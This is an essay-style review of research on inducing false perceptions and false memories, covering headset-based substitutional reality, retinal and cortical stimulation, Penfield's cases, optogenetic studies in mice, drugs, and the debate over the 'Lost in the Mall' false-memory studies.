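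Later work supports the basic effect, including a study cited in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* that found it more strongly in people at high risk of psychosis. The explanation is less certain. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* treats a strong expectation as equivalent to slow learning from new evidence, and models with slow learning did not meet its criteria for a promising account. It also considers whether people who hallucinate are already inclined to hear things when they arrive at the laboratory. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* mentions studies consistent with this possibility, in which hallucination-prone people seemed to have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise.

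This dispute affects whether a deceiver should train the victim or choose her carefully. Either way, the evidence concerns barely audible sounds, and nobody has conditioned people to see something like a giant in an empty sky.

### Vividness and conviction

Vividness is how strong and detailed an experience is, and conviction is how sure the person is that the thing is really there. The experiments with gratings don't fully separate the two, because either might lead someone to answer "yes, it was real".

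Charles Bonnet syndrome shows that people can have vivid hallucinations without believing them. The condition is named after an eighteenth-century naturalist whose grandfather, Charles Lullin, had lost much of his sight to cataracts. Lullin saw people, birds, carriages and buildings that were not there. Like the children who remind themselves that their creepy figures aren't real, he knew that what he saw wasn't real. Dominic ffytche and colleagues, in "The anatomy of conscious vision" (1998), scanned people with the syndrome while they hallucinated, and found activity in the visual areas that normally handle the same kind of content, including parts of the fusiform gyrus. So a person may not believe a hallucination even when the visual activity behind it is much like that of perception.

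Dreams show the reverse. A dreamer may have only a vague impression of a person in the room, with no clear face or voice, and still be certain that it is her sister. Allan Hobson believed his dream even though it contradicted itself. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that she is dreaming. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) uses this case to distinguish two levels of reality monitoring. The dream still feels real at the perceptual level, but the dreamer judges at the cognitive level that it is not.

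This distinction offers another reading of Perky's experiment. One of her subjects said he would have thought the picture was real if he hadn't known he was imagining it. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the pictures may have felt real to such people, who attributed them to imagination because they could think of no other explanation. In 1910, few people would have suspected a hidden projector.

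### Where a deceiver would have to act

Reality monitoring offers little protection against a deceiver who works through the senses. Light from hidden projectors produces strong signals in the witness's eyes, and the check does not distinguish a giant in the clouds from a picture of one. The same is true if the deceiver replaces all her sensory input with equally strong signals.

The check is an obstacle to a deceiver who acts directly on the brain, for instance with electrical stimulation. If Dijkstra and Fleming's model is right, the deceiver could strengthen activity in visual areas until it crossed the threshold, but would have to control both what the witness saw and how strongly she saw it. Lowering the threshold might be easier, because her own imagination would then supply the images. But the deceiver would have little control over what she saw, and other stray images might start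 to seem real too.

Even a giant that looked entirely real might not convince her. Like Lullin, she could decide that something was wrong with her eyes or her brain, and a giant in the sky gives her more reason to think so than a stranger at a bus stop would. The deceiver would have to make the scene believable, perhaps by having other people scream, or make her believe it directly, as Descartes' demon could.

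A successful deception would probably also last. A week later, she will remember a detailed scene in a particular place but won't remember any effort to imagine it, so by Johnson and Raye's criteria it will seem like something she saw.

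## What can be done today by controlling the senses or the brain?

Researchers can already give people false signals at several points, from the sense organs to the brain. They can replace what reaches the eyes and ears, aim light at single cells in the retina, or pass current through the brain. Drugs change activity across the whole brain. These methods differ in how much control the researcher has over what a person experiences, and in whether the person takes it for real.

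### Recordings mistaken for the present

Suzuki, Wakisaka and Fujii (2012), in *Substitutional Reality System*, achieved one of the most complete deceptions so far using only a headset. They fitted 21 people with a display, a front-mounted camera and noise-cancelling headphones, and asked them to evaluate a new interface. At first the display showed live video from the camera, so each wearer saw the room she was in, and an experimenter asked her whether the headset was comfortable. Then, while she was turning her head, the researchers switched to a panoramic recording they had made earlier from the same spot. A sensor tracked her head, so she could look around the recorded room as she had the real one. The recorded experimenter asked simple questions and paused for her answers.

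All 21 people answered him, and all said afterwards that they had not noticed the switch. The picture was poor (640 by 480 pixels, 16 frames a second) and had no stereoscopic depth, but the live picture had looked much the same, so the poor quality gave nobody a reason to be suspicious.

One man, against instructions, even raised a hand in front of his face as a check and could not see it, because the recording did not include him. He was confused, but decided he must have put his hand somewhere out of view and went on answering questions.

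The researchers then played a less plausible recording, which showed the participant arriving for instructions, so that the wearer watched herself walk in and talk to the experimenter. Everyone realised that this was not live. Ten of them then saw a third recording, in which the experimenter announced that he was now really there. Seven believed him, although they had just learned what the headset could do. The other three noticed a difference in the sound. With only ten people, the true share who would believe him could be anywhere from about a third to nine tenths. When the researchers went back to the live picture and explained the trick, those who had believed the recording were often no longer sure whether they were seeing the real room.

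The 21 volunteers had a better check available, but none discovered it unaided. When someone moves her head, near objects shift against far ones. The recordings lacked this effect because the panoramic camera had stayed still. Ten other volunteers could usually tell a recording from the live room after the researchers told them about the effect. When these ten tried to spot the moment of the switch, they caught 76 per cent of switches while holding still but only 21 per cent while turning their heads fast. So the deception worked partly because of the timing of the switch and partly because the first 21 did not know what to check.

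The set-up required the wearer to stay in a chair, avoid looking at her own body and touch nothing, with no object within a metre and a half of her. Engineers have since removed some of these restrictions. *Subjective feeling of re‐experiencing past events using immersive virtual reality* describes a later system with sixteen cameras, stereoscopic pictures and surround sound, in which people could see their own hands, trunk and legs inside a recorded outdoor scene.

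Better equipment does not make every scene believable. *UnReal?*, a study of how real virtual scenes seem, found that people rated a scene as less real the more the researchers altered it. Raising the viewpoint, as if the person had grown, reduced the ratings more than lowering it by the same amount. The recorded experimenter fooled everyone by doing just what an experimenter would do. Someone who saw a giant over the hills would probably blame the headset, as all 21 participants did when they saw themselves come through the door.

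### A colour from single cells

A headset still relies on ordinary light, but in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) controlled the cells in the retina individually.

People see colour by comparing the responses of three kinds of cone cell, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their ranges overlap, so any ordinary light that excites the M cones also excites some L or S cones. The researchers mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's eye by type. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements with infrared light and fired 100,000 weak laser pulses a second, aiming only at the M cones.

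The five participants saw a blue-green that they described as more saturated than any they knew, which the researchers named "olo". Every participant tested on colour matching had to add white to olo before it matched the purest teal light available, which puts olo outside the normal range of colours. When the researchers deliberately aimed each pulse two cells off target, participants saw only the laser's usual colour. Participants could tell which way a red line was tilted against an olo background.

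This is good evidence for the bell-wire argument, in which the butler cannot tell where on the wire someone has pulled. No object produces the signal in the eye that olo does, yet the participants saw a colour. They knew they were looking into a laboratory instrument, so they had no reason to wonder whether the colour was real.

The patch of colour was 0.9 degrees across, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the person had to keep her eyes fixed on a point to one side of it. Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones absorbed went to the intended cell. They calculate that a patch two degrees across, with the eyes free to move, would take about 40,000 cones and ten million pulses a second, which is a hundred times as many pulses for five times the area. A giant 30 degrees high and 30 degrees wide would cover more than a thousand times the area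 of the original patch.

The pulses also have to change constantly. If each cone receives an unchanging signal, the colour fades within ten seconds, because normal vision depends on the image moving across the retina. A deceiver at this level would have to imitate the effects of the victim's eye movements as well as the scene.

### Sight for people who are blind

Doctors can put artificial signals into the visual system to restore some sight. In "Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD", Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) tested a small chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision. Glasses with a camera send the picture to the chip as infrared light, and the chip stimulates the surviving cells. Of the 32 people whom the researchers assessed after a year, 26 could read meaningfully smaller letters than before.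 The images are coarse and colourless, and the patients are not deceived, because they know that the images come from the chip.

Other implants bypass the eye. Electric current in the visual cortex makes people see small spots of light, called phosphenes. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* traces the idea of a cortical implant to 1968, when Brindley and Lewin implanted an array of electrodes in a blind woman and she saw light in the left half of her visual field. Engineers hoped that many phosphenes would combine into a picture, as pixels do on a screen.

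Stimulating several electrodes in the visual cortex at once mostly does not make a person see a recognisable shape. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) stimulated five electrodes at once in one participant and expected five spots, but the participant saw two large ones. The researchers compare this with pressing several probes arranged in a Z into someone's palm, which feels like a shapeless touch. If one probe traces the Z instead, the person recognises it immediately. They therefore activated the electrodes in sequence, and shared current between neighbouring electrodes so that the spot seemed to travel smoothly between them.

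The method worked with very few electrodes. One blind participant, with six in use, named the right letter shape in 37 of 40 trials, when guessing would have given about ten. The participant was in no doubt about the shapes, and called one "N as in Nancy". Another blind participant got 14 of 15 right from a set of five patterns. A sighted patient scored lower, with 15 of 23 from a set of four. The first participant could also report whether a line was moving up or down, at up to 86 times a minute.

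This result matters for the question of fabrication because these people saw shapes that someone else had chosen. But the shapes were single strokes of light, and the researchers had to learn each person's visual map before they could produce them. With the blind participants, they did this by asking where each spot appeared, and a deceiver could hardly ask a victim for that kind of help.

There are ways round this. In the sighted patient, Beauchamp's team worked out the map by recording from the electrodes while the patient looked at a screen. Fabrizio Grani and colleagues (2025), in "Neural Correlates of Phosphene Perception in Blind Individuals", recorded from two blind volunteers through the implants they were stimulating, and found that the activity indicated whether the person had seen a spot. The 2023 review of brain–computer interfaces describes monkeys with larger implants, with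 1,024 channels in two visual areas, that recognised letters made of phosphenes.

### Voices and scenes from the temporal lobe

Electrical current applied to the early visual areas of the brain makes people see spots and lines. Applied further along the visual pathway, it occasionally makes them experience something much more like an episode from life.

In 1934 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield was operating in Montreal on a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy, known as J. V. She was awake, since the brain feels no pain and Penfield needed her to report what she felt. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) recounts that when her temporal lobe was stimulated, she cried out that a crowd was shouting at her for doing something wrong. When Penfield's team questioned her, she said she could hear her mother and brothers.

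Penfield collected many such reports. One patient heard a tune and was convinced that there was a radio in the operating theatre. *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) describes another, a young South African who seemed to himself to be laughing with his cousins on a farm at home but remained fully aware that he was on an operating table in Montreal. A radio in an operating theatre is easy to believe in, whereas a farm in South Africa clashed with everything else the second patient could see.

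Penfield thought the current replayed a permanent record of past experience, like a strip of film with a soundtrack. Later evidence doesn't fit this well. In "The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience" (1963), he and Phanor Perot reported such experiences in only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes they had stimulated. Jonathan Curot and colleagues' review of eighty years of cases, "Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation" (2017), found that most of the memories had little detail and only a few were of particular events. Sjöberg puts the number of patients with such experiences in the published literature at about 112.

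Reports of this kind from awake surgery have also stopped. In *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020) found none in surgical publications since Penfield's, even though surgeons still stimulate the brains of awake patients. They attribute this mainly to changes in anaesthetics, current settings and the time available for questioning patients. Another possibility is that Penfield's current often failed to reach the right place. Slovaronline's *cortical probing and hallucinations* quotes the neurologist Pierre Gloor and his colleagues, who held that these experiences occur only when deeper limbic structures, which handle memory and emotion, also become active.

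Sjöberg offers another explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. The current may produce a scrap of sound or imagery that the patient mistakes for a memory. J. V.'s electrode was next to the part of the brain that handles hearing. On this account, she heard a confused noise, tried to make sense of it, and settled on her family when someone asked. A 1982 experiment supports this explanation. When surgeons stimulated the same region while patients tried to pick out faces and lines they had seen moments earlier, the patients more often "recognised" ones they had not seen.

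The old cases can't show whether Penfield or Neisser was right, because there is no recording of what J. V.'s family once shouted. If Penfield was right, a deceiver with an electrode could only replay experiences the victim had already had. If Neisser was right, the deceiver could give the victim a new experience, but most of its content would come from her own mind and the questions people ask her.

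Choosing which scene a person sees is no easier. Megevand and Groppe (2014), in *Seeing Scenes*, stimulated a region that responds selectively to places. According to The Finch and Pea's *Zapping Brains, Seeing Scenes* (2014), their patient saw a train station from his own neighbourhood during one stimulation, and a staircase and a closet stuffed with something blue during another. The researchers could bring back the staircase and closet by repeating the stimulation, but they had not chosen that scene and could not have predicted it.

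The same is true of voices. Sjöberg cites a study in which the voices patients heard mostly had no specific words. *Evoking artificial speech perception through invasive brain stimulation for brain-computer interfaces* treats intelligible artificial speech as a goal for future work. Current methods therefore fall well short of producing Hanson's giant, who complains about logic-chopping.

### How often it works, and whether people believe it

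Electrical stimulation of the brain is less powerful than striking cases suggest. *Neural Substrates of External and Internal Visual Sensations* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) covers 144 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, of whom 40 saw anything when doctors turned on the current. In those 40 patients, 558 of the 6,272 contacts tested, or about 9 per cent, had a visual effect. The rate was about half in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, and zero in the part of the frontal lobe that the team examined.

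All 40 patients had at least one experience that seemed to be in front of their eyes, and seven also had images that seemed to be in the mind. Li and colleagues report that patients who saw things in front of them realised at the same time that nothing was there. One patient described "something like a grain of water" in the right eye. The patients were in hospital and expected doctors to stimulate their brains, so it was easy to disbelieve what they saw. But they did not know when the current was on, so they must have relied on what the images looked like, on their situation, or on both.

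A patient's illness also affects what electrical stimulation makes them feel. *Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole* reports that stimulating the front end of the temporal lobe caused symptoms in 33 of 50 patients, and that 17 patients recognised what they felt as wholly or partly familiar from their seizures. Results from people with epilepsy may therefore not apply to healthy people.

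Some stimulation seems to act on feeling instead of content. In *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, Picard, Mulatti and colleagues describe three patients in whom current in the insula produced ecstatic states, although their seizures had never done so. Only two such cases were known before. People who have ecstatic seizures often report bliss and a sense of clarity or certainty. This is the closest that stimulation has come to the demon's shortcut of producing conviction directly. But a general sense of certainty is not a belief in any particular thing, and the evidence comes from only five patients.

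### Mice that act as if they saw stripes

Electrodes are imprecise because their current spreads to every cell nearby. In mice, researchers can be much more precise by genetically modifying neurons to respond to light and then using lasers to activate the particular cells they want.

Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues, in "Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles" (2019), trained mice to lick when they saw stripes of a certain orientation. The researchers found groups of neurons that fired together when the mice saw those stripes. Some cells in each group tended to set off the rest. Activating just two of these cells could trigger the whole group, and the mice then licked even though the screen showed no stripes.

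In the same year, James Marshel and colleagues published "Cortical Layer–Specific Critical Dynamics Triggering Perception", a study of mice that had learned to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. When the researchers activated roughly twenty or fewer brain cells that respond most strongly to one orientation, the mice behaved as they would when shown real stripes of that orientation. The activity spread to other cells of the same type and came to resemble the activity that real stripes produce.

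So a deceiver may not need to control every cell involved in an experience. The brain can complete a familiar pattern from a small part of it, much as the player in Dennett's party game builds a story from a few yes-or-no answers. This helps a deceiver only with patterns the brain already has, and these mice had seen the stripes many times.

A lick is also weak evidence of what a mouse experienced. The mice had only a couple of possible responses, and the stimulation might have prompted the right one without making them see anything. The match with natural brain activity makes it more likely that they saw stripes, but a mouse can't say whether the stripes looked real. Nobody has done this in people, since it would mean altering their neurons and opening a window in the skull. Other teams have used related methods to give mice false memories.

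### Drugs and belief

Drugs produce far richer hallucinations than any electrode does. Under psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, people typically see patterns, walls that seem to breathe and, with their eyes closed, elaborate scenes. They usually remember that they took a drug and attribute what they see to it.

Drugs that cause delirium, such as those that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, can make people hold conversations with absent friends or reach for objects that are not there. The visions are often ordinary, and people often accept them without question because the drug also confuses their thinking. They may even forget that they took it. Afterwards they tend to remember the episode poorly, if at all, so these drugs would be of little use to a deceiver who needed someone to recall the false experience much later.

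The look of a hallucination does not by itself explain the difference. Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, ran panoramic videos through an image-recognition network to imitate hallucinations and showed the results in a headset. Viewers see a scene distorted in a drug-like way, but their judgement is unaffected.

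Knowing the cause doesn't always prevent belief, either. In "Survey of Entity Encounter Experiences" (2020), Alan Davis and colleagues questioned 2,561 people who had met an apparently independent being after taking the psychedelic DMT. All of them knew about the drug, yet most thought that the being was conscious and intelligent and existed in a real but different dimension. More than half of those who had been atheists before the encounter no longer were afterwards. The researchers recruited people who had already had such an encounter, so the survey can't show how common these encounters are. But it does show that someone can know that a drug brought on an experience and still take the experience as evidence, perhaps because she thinks the drug let her perceive something that was already there.

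### The distance to a chosen, detailed and believed scene

The headset comes nearest to letting someone choose a scene, show it in detail and have it believed. Suzuki, Wakisaka and Fujii did this in reasonable detail and convinced every participant, using an ordinary room, a recording of real events and people who had agreed to wear the headset. None of the methods that act on the brain does as well. Beauchamp's team chose the shapes people saw but could draw only strokes of light. Penfield and Mégevand produced richer experiences but had almost no control over their content. People with delirium believe their hallucinations, but nobody can choose what they see.

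Many of the remaining obstacles to creating a convincing false scene are engineering problems. Beauchamp, in remarks reprinted in Technology Networks' *Blind adults were able to see letters traced on their brain*, points out that the primary visual cortex contains half a billion neurons and that his team had stimulated only a small fraction of them with a handful of electrodes. More electrodes would help only if each affected fewer cells, because the spots of light produced by neighbouring electrodes merge. Light aimed at single cells avoids that problem in mice, but so far only over a tiny part of the brain. A scene with sound and touch would need the same precision in several brain areas at once, and every signal would have to adjust as the victim moved.

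A separate obstacle is that nobody knows which cells to activate to make someone perceive a churchyard, and more equipment would not solve this. The early visual areas contain an orderly map of the visual field, which is why Beauchamp could trace a letter on them. Nobody has a comparable map for the areas where stimulation brings up a staircase or a crowd of voices. The right cells probably differ from person to person, because they depend on what each has seen and learned, so a deceiver would have to study the victim's brain for some time first.

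Where researchers have closely imitated the usual signal, people have had the experience that goes with it, and olo suggests that even a signal with no natural cause can produce an experience. These experiments are too small to prove that a whole scene could be produced this way, but none of them points to a limit in principle on how things can be made to seem.

It is harder to judge whether a deceiver could control belief. Even if an artificial perception of a giant were strong enough to pass the brain's check on what is real, the victim could still reason that the giant wasn't there, as the patient from South Africa did. The drugs that reliably prevent such reasoning also damage memory and attention. Nobody has yet made a clear-headed person believe in one particular impossible thing by acting on her brain alone, and nobody knows whether conviction can be changed separately from the rest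 of her thinking. For now, a deceiver would do better to choose a scene that the victim is already prepared to believe.

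## Can suggestion make people remember events that never happened?

A deceiver can get a witness to vouch for a false event without making her perceive it, by persuading her afterwards that she remembers it. Psychologists have been doing this to volunteers since the 1990s in memory implantation studies, where they try to make people remember an invented event as part of their own past. They use only written stories and interviews. This is the lowest level of access, because they control only what other people tell the volunteer.

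The research grew out of a dispute over adults who came to remember childhood sexual abuse during psychotherapy. Some psychologists suspected that suggestive techniques had created some of these memories. Elizabeth Loftus had already shown that misleading questions can change the details of what people remember. In "The Formation of False Memories" (1995), she and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could create a memory of a whole event.

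Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 adults four short stories each about their own childhood, all supposedly from a relative. Three were true, but the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. After the participants had completed a written booklet and two interviews, the researchers judged that six of the 24 remembered the invented event fully or partly. They called this an "existence proof" and said it could not show how many people are susceptible. That was wise, because with only 24 people the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 12 to 45 per cent. They didn't explain how they decided what counted as a partial memory, and psychologists have argued about that ever since.

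### Getting lost in Dunnes Stores

In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants, each paired with an older relative, usually their mother.

The relative first described real events from the participant's childhood, leaving out anything traumatic and any story the family often told. She also described a typical shopping trip from when the participant was about five, including where they went, who came along and what would have caught the child's eye. Then she said whether the participant had ever got lost in a shopping centre or department store, and how sure she was. The researchers dropped 63 people, a third of those who started, because their relatives thought they might have got lost this way. The relatives of the remaining 123 were confident they had not.

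The researchers used the details of the shopping trip to fill in a template. One participant read about running ahead of their mother into Dunnes Stores in Charleville to look at the sweets, losing her, and crying until an elderly lady helped. The shopping story always came third of the four. Participants wrote down everything they could remember about each event, or wrote that they didn't remember it.

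One to two weeks later, an interviewer who knew neither the participant nor the relative held a 20 to 30 minute video interview with the participant, covering each event. Interviewers were friendly but kept pressing for more, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". They held a second interview after another week or two.

One participant remembered nothing in the first interview, but by the second could picture running down some stairs into a branch of the clothes shop Penneys and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The template included an elderly lady but didn't describe her. The participant found the change odd and said, "last week I didn't remember any of this".

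Two coders read each transcript and recorded a full memory if the person substantially remembered the event, a partial memory if the person remembered some part of it, and no memory if the person only speculated. In the initial survey, 15 per cent of participants had a full or partial memory of getting lost. This rose to 19 per cent in the first interview and 35 per cent, or 43 people, in the second. Ten of the 43 had a full memory (8 per cent of all participants) and 33 had a partial one (27 per cent).

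Most of these memories were weaker than real ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people with a false memory rated its clarity at 3.20 on average, compared with 6.14 for their true memories. They were also less willing to testify in court that the event had happened (3.49 against 6.66). When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was invented, 85 per cent of participants correctly identified it. Even if every wrong guess came from someone with a false memory, more than half of that group must have guessed correctly. Guessing was easier because many of the true stories turned out to be family favourites, which participants could rule out.

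### Remembering and believing

Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants directly whether they remembered each event. Only 17 of the 123 participants (14 per cent) said they remembered getting lost. Secondary accounts sometimes misreport this figure. For example, *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) at one point describes the 14 per cent as a share of the people the researchers judged to have false memories, which would be only six people.

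Another 64 participants, or 52 per cent, did not remember getting lost but believed it had happened. This belief was false but not unreasonable, because as far as they knew, their own mother had described the event, and people rely on their parents for most of what they know about being five.

Murphy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed they had once had a good or bad experience with a food changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered the experience. A false belief may therefore be enough for a deceiver who wants a witness to act as though something happened. He needs to give her a false memory only if she has to say that she was there and saw it.

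Even fewer people came to remember the event because of the interviews. Eight of the 17 had already reported a memory in the survey, before the interviews, and some of them may really have got lost as children. Of the 105 people who reported no memory in the survey, nine said at the end that they remembered the event.

The researchers also tested whether these accounts would convince other people. They recruited 1,006 mock jurors online and had them read extracts from the second interviews, without warning them that some of the events were invented. In 39 per cent of cases, the jurors thought the participant was remembering the invented event. When the participant had claimed to remember it, 70 per cent of jurors believed it had happened. But 58 per cent believed it even when the participant had claimed neither to remember nor believe it.

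So most jurors accepted the event whatever the participant thought about it. One likely reason is that the interviewer asked about the event as if it had happened, for instance by referring to "the time that you got lost". Szojka and colleagues object that a real jury would also hear cross-examination and instructions about the burden of proof, which is a good reason not to apply the 70 per cent to trials. But a deceiver's victim usually tells her story to friends, who don't cross-examine her.

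### Why the rates vary so much

Other memory implantation studies have produced very different rates. Alan Scoboria and colleagues, in "A Mega-Analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-Reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies" (2017), used a single scheme to recode 423 reports from earlier experiments. They classed 11 per cent as "robust" false memories, 11 per cent as "full" and 9 per cent as "partial", or about 30 per cent altogether. In another 23 per cent, the person accepted the suggestion to some degree without remembering the event.

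The highest well-known figure comes from Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter's "Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime" (2015). They falsely told 30 students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, the students had committed a theft or an assault and had contact with the police. They told another 30 that they had been through an upsetting event that wasn't a crime, such as a dog attack. Over three sessions, the interviewers used long pauses and social pressure, hinted that they knew more than they were saying, and got the students to picture the event. Shaw and Porter reported that 70 per cent of the crime group developed a false memory.

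Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek later recoded the same transcripts. They pointed out that a student could meet Shaw and Porter's criteria by accepting the story and imagining plenty of details, without seeming to remember it. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reports that when Wade and her colleagues separated remembering from believing, the rate fell, but 30 per cent of the students on one established coding scheme and 26 per cent on another still seemed to remember a crime they had never committed. Ordinary readers of the transcripts mostly agreed with the stricter coding.

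The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews take the most sceptical view of these studies. Their 2016 review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, covered 22 sets of results. On average, 47 per cent of participants had some experience resembling memory, which could be as little as a vague image or a speculation. Only 15 per cent had what they call a full memory, which also requires the person to be confident that it is real. The 15 per cent figure rests on limited evidence, since only eight of the 22 studies checked whether people accepted the experience as real, according to the British Psychological Society's *False memories of childhood abuse*.

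The technique also affects the result. In Brewin and Andrews's review, the average rate of any memory-like experience was 46 per cent in studies that asked people to picture the event and 27 per cent in those that did not. Personal details, such as the name of the participant's teacher, also raised the rate. But two studies that shared an investigator and suggested the same balloon ride in the same country got rates of 5 per cent and up to 41 per cent on a stricter measure, so nobody can say precisely how well a given technique will work.

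Suggestion also works better when the event is plausible. In one experiment by Pezdek and her colleagues, three of 20 people falsely remembered getting lost in a mall, but none remembered receiving an enema. In another, with 51 students, 22 per cent falsely remembered a religious event that was plausible for them, and 6 per cent remembered one that was not.

### From 35 per cent to 4 per cent

Murphy's team published its transcripts, and Andrews and Brewin (2024) used them in *Lost in the Mall?* to recode the 43 accounts that counted as false memories. They divided the invented story into six core details: the child's age, getting lost for a long time, the place, the crying, the elderly woman's help and the reunion with the family.

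These 43 people explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 of the six details. The average was 2.70 for those with full memories and 1.09 for those with partial memories, and nobody recalled more than four. Two of the ten people with full memories and 19 of the 33 with partial memories did not explicitly recall getting lost.

Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 described a similar event that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. One person they quote in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* didn't really remember the suggested event, but said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". If so, at least one relative's confident denial was probably wrong.

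Andrews and Brewin then excluded people with possible real experiences, required a minimum of core details, and took account of what participants themselves said they remembered. This left five people, or 4 per cent of the sample. The same interviews can therefore support very different rates:

| What counts | Who decides | People | Share of all 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the event or believing it happened | Participants | 81 | 66% |
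| A full or partial memory | Murphy's coders | 43 | 35% |
| Answering "yes" when asked whether they remember it | Participants | 17 | 14% |
| A full memory | Murphy's coders | 10 | 8% |
| A memory that passes all the exclusions | Andrews and Brewin | 5 | 4% |

The estimated rate depends much more on how false memory is defined than on the size of the sample. Murphy's coders put the rate at 35 per cent, and if their judgments are accepted, chance variation in who took part leaves the true rate between about 27 and 44 per cent. Changing the definition lowers the estimate from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

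Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that people reconstruct their memories, true or false, from whatever they have, so a false memory will naturally contain pieces of real events, general knowledge and guesswork. They add that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice.

They are right that a memory can be false even if parts of it are real. Suppose a woman got lost on a beach at seven, and after two interviews she remembers getting lost in Dunnes Stores at five, with the panic she felt on the beach. Her memory of Dunnes Stores is false. But Andrews and Brewin say that the participants with real experiences clearly distinguished them from the suggested event. If the woman remembers only the beach, she has no false memory. But she might remember both the beach and the shop, and excluding everyone with a similar real memory would then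 leave out her false one. So 4 per cent is probably too low, even by Andrews and Brewin's own standards.

It can be hard to tell a false memory from a memory of a similar real event. In an earlier study, researchers suggested to students that they had once spilt a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. One student came to remember bumping a table under a tree, so that some glasses tipped over onto people, but thought there was probably no pitcher on the table. The researchers counted this as a clear false memory. Brewin and Andrews suggest that memories like it may come from real events similar to the one suggested, and we can't tell from the transcript alone which it was.

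Murphy and Greene (2025) object to the counting in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*. As Drouin and colleagues describe the reply, Murphy and Greene point out that none of the people with full memories mentioned being five, and that someone telling the story naturally would have little reason to. The count also gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as getting lost, and it ignores how clear the memory seemed to the participant. This is a fair criticism of the average of 1.47 out of six, but it explains less well why so many people with partial memories didn't recall getting lost, which was the point of the story.

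Neither side's coding was very reliable. Psychologists measure how well coders agree with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of transcripts and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Murphy's coders had a kappa of 0.6, and a third person had to settle their disagreements. For Andrews and Brewin, kappa was as low as 0.49 for some judgements. Szojka and colleagues say that psychologists usually want at least 0.8, or sometimes 0.7, and they doubt that another team using either coding guide would get the same results.

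The figure of 14 per cent avoids this problem because it comes from the participants' own answers. But they may have answered "yes" partly to please the interviewer. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, surveyed them again three days after the second interview, and 17 per cent of those who replied said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. It isn't clear how many of these had claimed to remember the event. Still, 14 per cent seems the best of the three figures for estimating how many people would sincerely say they remember, which is the question that matters most here.

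### Undoing a false memory

At the end of the second interview, the researchers told participants that they had made up the story and explained why. They also explained how memories can go wrong and how remembering differs from believing. Greene and colleagues then measured what remained:

- Seventeen people (14 per cent) had said that they remembered the event before the explanation. Thirteen (11 per cent) still did immediately afterwards, and six of the 101 who answered the later survey (6 per cent) did so three days later.
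- Sixty-four people (52 per cent) had believed in the event without remembering it. Immediately after the explanation, only eight people (7 per cent) believed it had happened, and eight (8 per cent) did so three days later.

Belief dropped sharply within minutes, while memories faded more slowly. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event straight after the explanation, nine no longer believed in it, a state called a non-believed memory. One participant who still felt the event was real said that "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". People who had rated their false memory as clearer and easier to recall were more likely to keep it. Three days later, only two people both remembered the event and believed in it, and both seemed to be thinking of another time when they may really have got lost.

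The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered a man trying to kidnap him when he was a small child, and his nanny fighting the man off. Years later, he learned that the nanny had made the story up. He stopped believing it but could still picture the attack vividly.

In "Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Can Be Reversed" (2021), Aileen Oeberst and colleagues suggested plausible but false childhood events to participants over three interviews. The interviewers told some participants that the stories came from their parents, but otherwise put little pressure on them. With others, the interviewers used guided imagery, praised every new detail and urged them to try harder. By the third interview, 27 per cent of the first group and 56 per cent of the second had false memories, according to Greene and colleagues' summary. The researchers also found that people can sometimes discard a false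 memory before anyone tells them that it is false.

The researchers then reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained that people partly reconstruct what they remember. The rates fell to 15 and 23 per cent. But many people in the second group still believed the events had happened. A year later, after a full explanation, about a quarter still remembered or accepted them. Greene and colleagues note that some of these events may really have happened.

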